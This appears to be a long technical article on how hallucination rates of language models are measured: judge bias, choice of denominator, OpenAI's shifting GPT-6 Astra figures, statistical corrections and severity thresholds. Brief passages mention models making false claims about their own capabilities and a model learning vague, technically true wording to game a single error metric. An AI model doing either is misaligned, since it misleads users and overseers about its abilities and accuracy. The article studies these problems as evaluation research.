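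The same card describes a judge that may have penalised better research. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions with reference answers, ChatGPT agent answered 7.9% wrongly, against 4.6% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI reviewed the failures and found some where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the marking scheme, for instance where Wikipedia may have been inaccurate and a model that copied it would have been marked correct. OpenAI didn't report how many failures were of this kind, so it is unclear whether they account for the agent's higher rate.

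(Browsing itself matters far more on this test. Without web access, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 46% for o3, ten times the figure with browsing.)

OpenAI also labels simulated ChatGPT traffic for deceptive behaviour, and one of its categories is "fabricated facts". In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported a possible rise in this category but suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false alarms. The false alarm rate may also differ between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If the rates do differ, even the direction of the change would be unreliable, as in the earlier example where the worse model received the lower measured rate.

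OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6's overall rate of fabricated facts was very low and that the judge for this category had lower precision, meaning a smaller share of its flags were correct. Lower precision is expected when real fabrications are rare.

### The Astra figure that halved and came back

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a table that included an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the figures changed twice within about a day.

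| Copy of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |

Under the middle version, Astra's error rate was less than a quarter of Sol's instead of about a third, even though the absolute gap between the models shrank from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4. When both rates fall by a similar number of points, the lower one falls by a larger proportion, so a small change to a test can make a model's relative advantage look much larger.

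An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain what changed in the hallucination benchmark or why the original figures returned. OpenAI did give a specific reason for another change on the page, to Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, saying that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

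Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and left out the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can judge whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% is surprising. It would mean a change in about two verdicts on a 100-item test but 110 on a 5,000-item test, which would point to a change in the model, the judge or the settings.

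Reuel and Hardy also described rerunning a test under different conditions to get the best score. OpenAI disclosed a version of this in a note to its announcement, which says that scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort. Choosing the best of several settings tends to overstate a model's performance, especially on a small test where some of the differences are chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising because the model, the settings and the judge are all still changing shortly before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score.

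On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a different test, HealthBench, which covers health advice. It attributed the error to a misconfiguration in a dated note in the system card.

The benchmark probably measures misleading claims by Astra about its own capabilities, rather than the general accuracy of its statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it under alignment, alongside tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" for such claims, which might include saying it can open a file it has no access to. OpenAI reports that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make inaccurate statements of this kind, and the table's rates of 12.2% and 4.2% differ by a factor of 2.9. The announcement doesn't explicitly connect the table entry to that evaluation, but the numbers fit closely.

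Astra's 4.2% probably counts mistakes about the model itself, while GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5% counts mistakes about the world, so the similar figures are not good evidence that factual accuracy barely changed in a year.

### Short answers and the choice of denominator

Tests with short answers don't require splitting a response into claims, because each question has one reference answer. But they do require a decision about how to score a model that declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA without web access. GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The older model therefore scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

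Even after choosing to count wrong answers, one can divide them by three different totals.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions that the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Questions that the model didn't answer correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI uses the first total for its SimpleQA hallucination rate. The second comes closest to a claim-level error rate because it leaves out questions the model didn't answer. By that measure, the newer model's advantage looks much smaller, and its answers were still wrong more often than right.

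When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, introduced its AA-Omniscience test in 2025, it defined the leaderboard's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, but a high rate doesn't mean that most of the model's answers are false.

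The three error rates can differ widely, as they do for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the model, reports that it answered 60.1% of the questions in a test called 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. If the remaining 27.0% were all wrong, its error rate is 27% of all questions, 31% of those it attempted, and 68% of those it didn't get right. The summary also gives scores of 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, but these are shares of correct answers and don't show whether the model answered the other questions wrongly or declined to answer them.

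Dividing wrong answers by the questions a model didn't get right can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, 15 wrongly and declines 5, while model B answers 30 correctly, 35 wrongly and declines 35. Model A gives fewer than half as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate under this definition is 75% (15 out of 20), compared with 50% (35 out of 70) for model B. A leaderboard that ranks models by this rate would therefore put model B ahead.

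## Repeated runs, error bars and correction with human labels

Most published error rates would change slightly if the developer ran the test again. When OpenAI revised Astra's scores, a spokesperson said the usual noise was a few percentage points. Repeating a test shows how large this noise is, but human labels are needed to find out whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

### What each rerun measures

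Chance enters a measured error rate in at least five places.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the test contains | Draw new questions, or resample the old ones | The model and the judge |
| The model's answers | Ask the same questions again | The questions |
| Splitting | Split the saved answers again | The answers |
| Search results | Search again for the same claims | The claims |
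| The judge's verdicts | Judge the same claims again | The claims and the saved evidence |

Asking the questions again produces new claims, searches and verdicts as well as new answers, so it measures several kinds of noise at once. To separate them, researchers have to judge each set of answers more than once.

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, did this with questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They asked each chatbot the same 120 questions three times, and a panel of three judge models graded each set of answers three times. The score is the share of 5,414 expected claims that the answers contain. GPT-5.5 Thinking averaged 59.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers and 0.15 points between gradings of the same answers. For all three chatbots tested, scores varied more between sets of answers than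 between gradings, so the researchers recommend spending money on new answers before extra gradings.

Those nine scores come from three sets of answers, each graded three times. Scores for the same set share the chance variation in its answers, so they are not independent. Shaik and colleagues therefore calculate the 95% confidence interval from the three sets, which gives ±1.11 points. Treating all nine scores as independent would give about ±0.3.

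Even the wider interval applies only to those 120 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models whose answers never change between runs. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. A different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of about five questions.

Search results can change over time even if the judge stays the same. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, repeated their web searches after about three months. The old and new top-three results had an average overlap of 0.47 for one set of questions and 0.40 for another, where 1 means the same links. The share of wrong verdicts hardly changed in that experiment, but they could only find this out by repeating the searches.

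### More runs don't correct a biased judge

The strict judge from the earlier illustration reports an error rate of 8.75% on average when 5% of claims are wrong. If it judged the same claims 100 times, the average would be very close to its usual rate for that text, which is still too high. The interval around the average would get narrower without moving towards 5%.

Repeated runs can show that a judge is consistent, but they can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% interval for the average factual-correctness score was only 0.009 wide. The intervals were still about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so the ranking can only separate models into broad tiers.

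Changing the judge reveals more. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and found that their consistent tendencies to score high or low accounted for more than 94% of the benchmark variance at the default settings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance on a safety benchmark, more than any other source. Neither result concerns factual claims, but the five judges that scored the dental coaches differed just as clearly.

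This is compatible with Shaik's finding that the judges added little noise. The same panel graded everything in that test, so its strictness didn't vary and couldn't affect the spread.

### Claims from the same answer

Claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together, and a judge that finds the wrong web page may reject several of them at once. A confidence interval computed as if the claims were independent is therefore too narrow.

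Suppose the illustrative 4,000 claims come from 400 answers with ten claims each, and the judge flags 350 of them, or 8.75%. If the flags were independent of each other, the 95% interval would be about ±0.9 points. If the judge flagged every claim in 35 answers and none in the other 365, the 4,000 claims would carry no more information than 400 yes-or-no results, and the interval would be about ±2.8 points. Real answers usually fall between these two cases.

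Resampling whole answers, a procedure called a cluster bootstrap, takes care of this without anyone having to estimate how strongly the errors cluster.

1. Draw 400 answers at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims and verdicts that belong to each drawn answer, and calculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
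4. Sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

If the test has several answers to each question, the unit to draw is the question, with all its answers.

### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer different questions, the one that happens to get easier questions will look better. Giving both models the same questions largely removes this effect.

Wang calculates how much paired comparisons and repeated attempts help on HumanEval, a test with 164 coding problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, the difference between their scores must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found across many tests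 that in paired comparisons, the randomness in the models' answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so collecting repeated answers is often worthwhile.

In a comparison of two models' factual error rates, the bootstrap should resample questions and keep both models' answers to each one, so that every round produces a difference between the two rates. The same judge should grade both models, with the same instructions and preferably with searches from the same week, because a change of judge between models would look like a change in accuracy. Pairing the answers doesn't correct for a judge that treats the two models differently.

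### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Human labels can show how far off a judge is. The measured rate m was equal to f + (s − f) × e, where e is the true error rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

e = (m − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a failure rate. Many other papers on judges estimate accuracy instead, so their "specificity" is sensitivity in this text.

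The strict judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. With a measured rate of 8.75%, the corrected estimate is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%, which matches the true rate.

In practice, s and f are also estimates. Suppose people label a random sample of 400 further claims from the same model and find 20 wrong and 380 correct. The judge had flagged 16 of the wrong claims and 19 of the correct ones, which gives the same s and f as before. If we treat claims as independent for simplicity, the interval around the corrected 5% runs from about 1.8% to 8.2%. The interval around the raw 8.75% is much narrower, from 7.9% to 9.6%, but it doesn't include the true rate.

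Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, f. If f were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would be 6.25%, and if f were 7%, the corrected rate would be 2.4%.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with the same judge as in their earlier example. They simulated a test with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except near the few levels where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out.

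They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs, and a tenth of the human votes served as the labelled sample. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. Win rates also reflect preferences, so this doesn't directly test the correction on factual errors.

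The human labelers in the illustration found 20 errors in 400 claims. Their labels alone give an error rate of 5%, with an interval from 2.9% to 7.1%. This is narrower than the corrected interval, so adding the judge's 4,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise.

This happens because the correction uses only s and f from the human labels, not the 5% error rate among the labelled claims. A better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, would reverse the result by shrinking the interval to about ±1.4 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena to beat the same number of human labels used alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of preferences.

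### Estimates below zero

When errors are rare, the formula can produce a negative error rate. Suppose only 0.5% of a model's claims are wrong. The strict judge should flag about 5.4% of all claims, but in a small test it might easily flag only 4%. The corrected error rate is then (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.75, or −1.3%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same problem in medical screening, where the estimate turns negative whenever the share of people who test positive is lower than the test's false positive rate.

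Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of how often reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. It also computes the interval sensibly, by resampling whole papers and drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds to reflect the limited number of human labels. A zero from this kind of calculation means that the rate couldn't be distinguished from the judge's false alarms, so there may still have been errors.

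The extreme case is the transaction monitor in *Catching One in Five*, which flagged nothing in one batch. When m is zero, the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the sensitivity, so only the human review could show that anything was wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the judge's average directly. People label a random sample of the claims, and the researchers compare the error rate from those labels with the judge's rate on the same sample. In the illustration, the judge flagged 35 of the 400 sampled claims (8.75%) and people rejected 20 (5%), so the judge's rate was 3.75 points too high. The judge also flagged 8.75% of the full 4,000 claims, and subtracting 3.75 points gives a corrected rate of 5%.

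A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best value here is about 0.4, because the strict judge's flags are only moderately informative. If the judge had flagged 10% of the full set, that would suggest the human sample contained slightly too few errors by chance, and PPI++ would raise the estimate from 5% to 5.5%.

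These are the approximate intervals for the same illustrative data, again treating claims as independent.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 4,000 claims | 8.75% | 7.9% to 9.6% |
| Human labels alone, 400 claims | 5% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5% | 1.8% to 8.2% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| PPI++ | 5% | 3.2% to 6.8% |

PPI++ is the only correction in the table that improves on the human labels alone, and the improvement is modest. Fiedler reports that in the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), PPI++ outperformed Rogan-Gladen most when the judge was poor.

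The labelled sample has to resemble the claims whose error rate is being measured. Suppose the 400 labels came from an older model with 20% of its claims wrong. At that rate the strict judge's misses and false alarms cancel out, so plain prediction-powered inference would make no adjustment and leave the new model's rate at 8.75%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5% if s and f were the same for both models. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this advantage in a simulation where the labelled answers differed in accuracy from the test answers but s and f were the same for both.

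### When the judge treats two models differently

That proviso about s and f often doesn't hold. In the earlier illustration, the judge caught half of model A's errors and 80% of model B's, so A's measured error rate was 3.45% and B's was about 4.2%, although B was more accurate. If a researcher corrects both rates with B's sensitivity, A's becomes 3.1% and B's becomes 4.0%. The models are still in the wrong order, and the gap between them has grown from 0.7 to 0.9 points.

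Fiedler found the same thing with the exam answers from Gemma and Qwen. These are the estimated accuracy gaps between the two models in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means Gemma was more accurate.

| Method | Biology (true gap +4.8) | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
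| Rogan-Gladen, same s and f for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate s and f | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Sharing one correction between the models made both comparisons worse than using no correction. Measuring s and f separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for biology was still more than 100 points wide. In biology, the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so s − f was only about 0.09, and dividing by it magnified sampling errors about elevenfold.

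PPI++ did best because it relies less on a judge that adds little information. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true gap. Fiedler recommends estimating s − f for each model before trusting any correction. If the values are low or clearly differ between models, only a weaker claim about which model is better is justified.

A research group that can afford to label claims from both models should therefore use each model's labels to correct that model's measured error rate. Borrowing s and f from another model saves money, but it assumes that these values are the same for both models, and differences between them can reverse rankings.

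### Seven orders instead of seven repeats

A judge that is given several answers at once may rate one higher because of its position in the list. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tried to average out this effect. Their judge is given the same four answers to a question in seven orders, and a formula combines its scores and rankings to pick the most factually reliable answer.

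On 300 questions, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 86.00% of the time with a single order and 91.33% with the consensus method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 86.33% to 89.67%. The consensus figures combine three complete runs of the seven-order procedure, or 21 calls per question. In a single logged run of that procedure, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% and Claude scored 88.00%.

The researchers also showed GPT-5.4 the answers in the same order seven times and combined the results in the same way. It scored 86.00%, the same as before. Repetition didn't help because each answer's position affected every run in the same way. Shuffling changed the positions between runs, so their effects could average out.

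The method fixes mistakes that depend on the order of the answers. It doesn't supply missing evidence or change how serious an error must be to count. Picking the best of four answers is also a different task from measuring an error rate, and a judge that checks one claim at a time has no answers to shuffle. The method might help a judge that receives several claims or search results together, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

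### Letting the judge abstain

Badshah and colleagues have a judge mark short answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, but let it abstain when its confidence is low. They measure confidence by the probabilities the judge assigns to the two verdicts.

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If it is confident enough, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results.
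3. If the judge still isn't confident enough, it abstains.

The researchers set the confidence thresholds using answers with known labels. They choose a limit on the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, such as 10%, and look for the thresholds that accept the most verdicts while keeping an upper confidence bound on that share below the limit. The bound holds with 95% confidence for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs weakens this guarantee, so the researchers also report a more conservative version that accounts for the search.

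The average share of wrong verdicts stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, model and question set, but the system had to abstain in some cases to achieve this. When Qwen3 8B judged answers from a model of the same kind, the system accepted these shares of verdicts.

| Limit on wrong verdicts | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
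| 20% | 100% | 74% |

TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. Without the search step, a limit of 20% would have allowed only 59% of verdicts on TriviaQA and 5% on HotpotQA, so the results depended mostly on the web evidence.

The "known" labels in the main experiment came from another language model, which compared the answers with reference answers. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with that model, even where that model is wrong. Each new judge, task or model to test also requires new thresholds.

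Selective judging makes individual verdicts more dependable, which is useful for deciding what to send to a human reviewer but less useful for estimating an overall error rate. The accepted cases are probably easier than the abstained ones, so their error rate is a poor guide to the rate for the rest. A 5% limit on wrong verdicts is also loose when errors are rare. If five of 100 accepted answers are wrong and the judge makes five mistakes, it could report an error rate anywhere from 0% (if it misses all five wrong answers) to 10% (if it catches them but also flags five correct ones). People would need to check a sample of both the accepted and the abstained cases to estimate the error rate for the whole test.

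### Choosing the best of several reruns

Evaluators who rerun a test may be tempted to report only the lowest error rate. Suppose a model's measured rate averages 8.75% over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the results follow a bell curve. The lowest of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 8.2%. If a rival with the same accuracy is run only once, the first model will appear, on average, to make about 7% fewer errors.

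The advantage grows with the noise and the number of attempts.

| Runs to choose from | Average gain, in standard deviations | Lowest rate if the standard deviation is 0.5 points | Lowest rate if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.0% | 7.2% |

An ordinary confidence interval around the best run's error rate doesn't account for that run having been chosen because its rate was lowest. Giving both models five runs and reporting each one's best makes the comparison fair only if their results are equally noisy, and both reported error rates will still be too low.

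The simplest remedy is to decide the number of runs in advance and report their average. Choosing among settings is harder to avoid, because a developer may have good reasons to look for the reasoning level or prompt that works best. OpenAI reports Astra's maximum score at any reasoning effort, which reflects both a real difference between settings and some of this luck. A developer can separate the two by choosing the setting on one group of questions and measuring the error rate on another.

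## Severity thresholds and what a report should state

A developer who fixes the number of runs in advance still has to decide how serious a mistake must be to count as an error. Some researchers have the judge score each answer, for example from 0 to 10, and count every answer below a cut-off as an error. Others set a rule for which mistakes count, such as ignoring rounding but counting a wrong dose.

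These two kinds of threshold can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a guide to Marrick Lighthouse makes nine correct claims and adds that the causeway stays dry at high tide, when it actually floods. A judge might give the answer 8 out of 10 because most of it is right. That score would pass a cut-off of 5, but the answer would fail under a rule that counts any dangerous error. *HumaniBench* (2025), a test of models that process images, scores hallucination from 0 to 100 according to both how serious the inventions are and what share of the answer is unsupported. A middling score could therefore mean one bad error or several small ones.

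### Cut-offs on a judge's score

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, used a score cut-off. They modified a common training method in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Their version swaps the marks when only the "better" answer contains a hallucination, and gives extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. They report that this training cut Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%.

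GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The researchers told it that it was "NOT a harsh critic" and should give credit for correct answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, and any answer that scored below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Score | Meaning in the rubric | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Completely correct | Passes | Passes |
| 8–9 | Mostly correct, with only minor inaccuracies | Passes | Passes |
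| 6–7 | Generally factual, with some issues | Passes | Counts |
| 5 | Noticeable factual problems | Passes | Counts |
| 4 | Noticeable factual problems | Counts | Counts |
| 0–3 | Major errors or hallucinations | Counts | Counts |

Scores of 4 and 5 have the same description, but only a 4 counts as an error. A cut-off of 8 would add the 5s and the 6–7 band, so the error rate would include every answer with more than minor inaccuracies.

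The rate at a cut-off of 8 can't be calculated from the published figures. After the new training, Qwen3 8B had an average score of 7.90 and a rate of 8.4%. If the judge gave whole-number scores, the rate at a cut-off of 8 could be anywhere from 8.4% to about 62%.

A different cut-off can also reverse a comparison. The standard version of the training raised Qwen2.5 14B's average score from 7.80 to 7.90, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 7.2% to 8.0%. With whole-number scores, the average equals 10 minus the sum of the rates at cut-offs 1 to 10. A higher average therefore requires a lower rate at one or more of the other cut-offs, and there the trained model would look better. Gemma 2 9B's results have the same pattern. (The differences are small enough to be chance, so neither version is clearly the more accurate.)

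When most answers are good, few fall below a low cut-off, so there is little to compare. Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts was 1.7% (about 14 answers) before the new training and 3.0% (about 24) after it.

Chaduvula's group also used GPT-4o mini to label the training data, but instructed it to be "an extremely strict factuality judge" and to count any vague, incomplete or unverifiable answer as a hallucination. The paper therefore has two definitions of hallucination, and using the strict one for the results would probably have produced much higher rates.

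The lenient judge's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with people's scores. This is good evidence that the judge and the people ranked answers similarly, but a judge could reach the same correlation while scoring every answer two points too high.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared the shares of AI answers that workers and model judges accepted. The workers had rated answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits, and they accepted 61.1%. Across 33 combinations of judge model and settings, the accepted share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, although every combination ranked the answers better than chance.

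A judge whose average score is close to that of human raters can still accept a different share of answers. One version of GPT-OSS 120B scored answers only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but accepted 17.3 percentage points more of them because many of its scores were close to the cut-off. These ratings measure usefulness at work, which is broader than factual accuracy, but any score with a cut-off can have the same problem. A cut-off of 5 or 8 has a definite meaning only for a specific judge and set of instructions.

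### Sorting 200 flagged claims by severity

The other kind of threshold applies to individual errors. In an invented test, models A and B answer travel questions and medical questions, and each model makes 1,000 claims on each subject. The judge flags 200 of the 4,000 claims, and reviewers sort the flags into four tiers:

- *Trivially false* claims, such as the rounded height of the tower.
- *Technically true but misleading* claims, such as the one about the reef.
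- *Material* errors, which could change what a reader decides, such as the wrong day for a ferry.
- *Dangerous* errors, which could get somebody hurt, such as the claim about the causeway.

A claim can fit more than one tier, so the reviewers put each flag in the most serious tier that applies. For example, the claim that a drug relieved pain in a trial may be technically true, but it is dangerous if it omits that the drug also caused strokes. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, similarly treats leaving out key details as a factual error when the omission misrepresents the facts.

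| Flagged claims | Travel, A | Travel, B | Medicine, A | Medicine, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially false | 14 | 26 | 44 | 8 |
| Technically true but misleading | 8 | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| Material | 7 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Dangerous | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

The claim-level error rate depends on how many tiers count.

| Errors that count | Travel, A | Travel, B | Medicine, A | Medicine, B |
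|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 3.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| All except trivially false | 1.6% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Material and dangerous | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Dangerous only | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

On travel, model A has the lower error rate at every threshold. On medicine, model B looks much better when every flag is counted, but A looks better once trivial errors are excluded. Across both subjects, each model has 100 flags in 2,000 claims, an error rate of 5.0%, but B made 11 dangerous errors and A made 3.

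Giving each error points for its severity avoids choosing a threshold but requires choosing the points. In a rubric for image descriptions, *Beyond Seeing* (2026) gives one point for a minor error, two for a moderate one and three for a major one, so three minor errors count as much as one major one. If the four tiers here get 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, B still does slightly better than A on medicine (102 points against 110), but if they get 0, 1, 3 and 10, A does much better (64 against 132).

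The travel result doesn't depend on this choice. Let N1 to N4 be the number of errors in each tier or a more serious one, and w1 to w4 the points for each tier. Then

total points = w1 × N1 + (w2 − w1) × N2 + (w3 − w2) × N3 + (w4 − w3) × N4

If more serious errors never get fewer points than less serious ones, none of these terms is negative, so a model with fewer errors at every threshold can't get more points in total.

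Real systems differ in their mix of severities. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded errors by 21 open-weight models on a nine-level scale and found that models with the same accuracy could differ about tenfold in their rate of catastrophic errors. It describes each model's mix with a formula from earthquake research, in which events become rarer by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude. Suppose two models make the same number of errors at the lowest level, but with each step up, errors become ten times rarer for the first model and three times rarer for the second. Two steps up, the second model makes about eleven times as many errors as the first.

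*HALAS* (2026) found a similar difference between speech-recognition systems. Some mainly inserted harmless words, while in others more than 38% of hallucinations badly distorted the meaning. Under FaithBench's labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from joint third to seventh when benign additions were counted.

"Severity" can also refer to how firmly a model asserts a falsehood rather than how much harm it could cause. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a five-level scale for how firmly a model asserts something that isn't in the picture, with hallucination beginning at level 3. *HalluScore* (2026) doesn't count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty. That is a sensible way to measure overconfidence, but it excludes cautiously worded errors that could still cause harm, such as giving a patient the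 wrong dose.

### One headline rate or the whole range

In the medical test, B's developer would prefer to publish the rate for all flags, and A's developer would prefer to count only material and dangerous errors. If both must choose a threshold before seeing the results, neither can pick the one that makes its model look better. A single rate is also easy to read and track over time.

A developer can improve a single error rate without making the answers much better. If only material errors count, a model could learn to replace definite claims with vague ones that are technically true. Its material errors would fall while its misleading claims increased, and only a table with every severity tier would show the change.

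Reporting the full range of thresholds makes results harder to game, but also harder to read. With four thresholds and several subjects, each developer can probably find a comparison in which its model does best, and some of those results will be due to chance. Error counts also become very small at the highest threshold. If two models were equally likely to make dangerous errors, ten such errors would still split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

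Sorting mistakes also matter more in the dangerous tier. If the reviewers wrongly put one in twenty of the trivial medical errors there, A's dangerous errors would rise from two to about four, while B's would hardly change.

A developer can get most of both benefits by choosing one threshold in advance for the headline figure and publishing the count for every tier below it. For general use, material and dangerous errors together seem the best headline figure, because this excludes trivial errors that could dominate the total, and the remaining errors are common enough to compare. Lyu and Thompson do something similar with scores. They take their main threshold of 7 from the survey that collected the ratings, and also calculate the share of answers that reach each threshold from 5 to 8.

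### When small details count

The right threshold depends on how readers will use the answer. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) argues that automatic summaries in healthcare, which may inform decisions about patients, should be judged by different criteria from summaries of book reviews on a forum.

In medicine, a misplaced decimal point can turn 0.5 milligrams into 5, and the difference between 170 and 175 beats per minute in the cardiology audit could put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. In law, a filing deadline that is wrong by one day can lose a case. An accurate quotation from a real judgment can still mislead if a higher court has since overturned that judgment.

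Readers may also be unable to tell which details matter. Someone planning a holiday can ignore a 40-centimetre error in the height of a lighthouse, but a patient may not know whether "with food" is a convenience or a safety instruction. There is therefore good reason for medical and legal tests to count errors in doses, deadlines and citations that a test of casual conversation might ignore.

Even in a medical answer, not every error should count. Getting the birth year of a drug's inventor wrong is trivial, and counting 44 errors of that kind would hide two dangerous ones. A severity rule works better if it names the details that always count in its field and gives examples of errors that count and errors that don't.

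### What a report needs

Each of the following disclosures prevents a particular misreading of an error rate.

| What the report states | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Judge model, version, full prompt and search dates | A change in the judge looks like a change in the model |
| How the judge splits answers into claims | Smaller or more obvious claims lower the rate unnoticed |
| How unsettled claims count, and how many there are | Readers mistake "no evidence found" for "false" |
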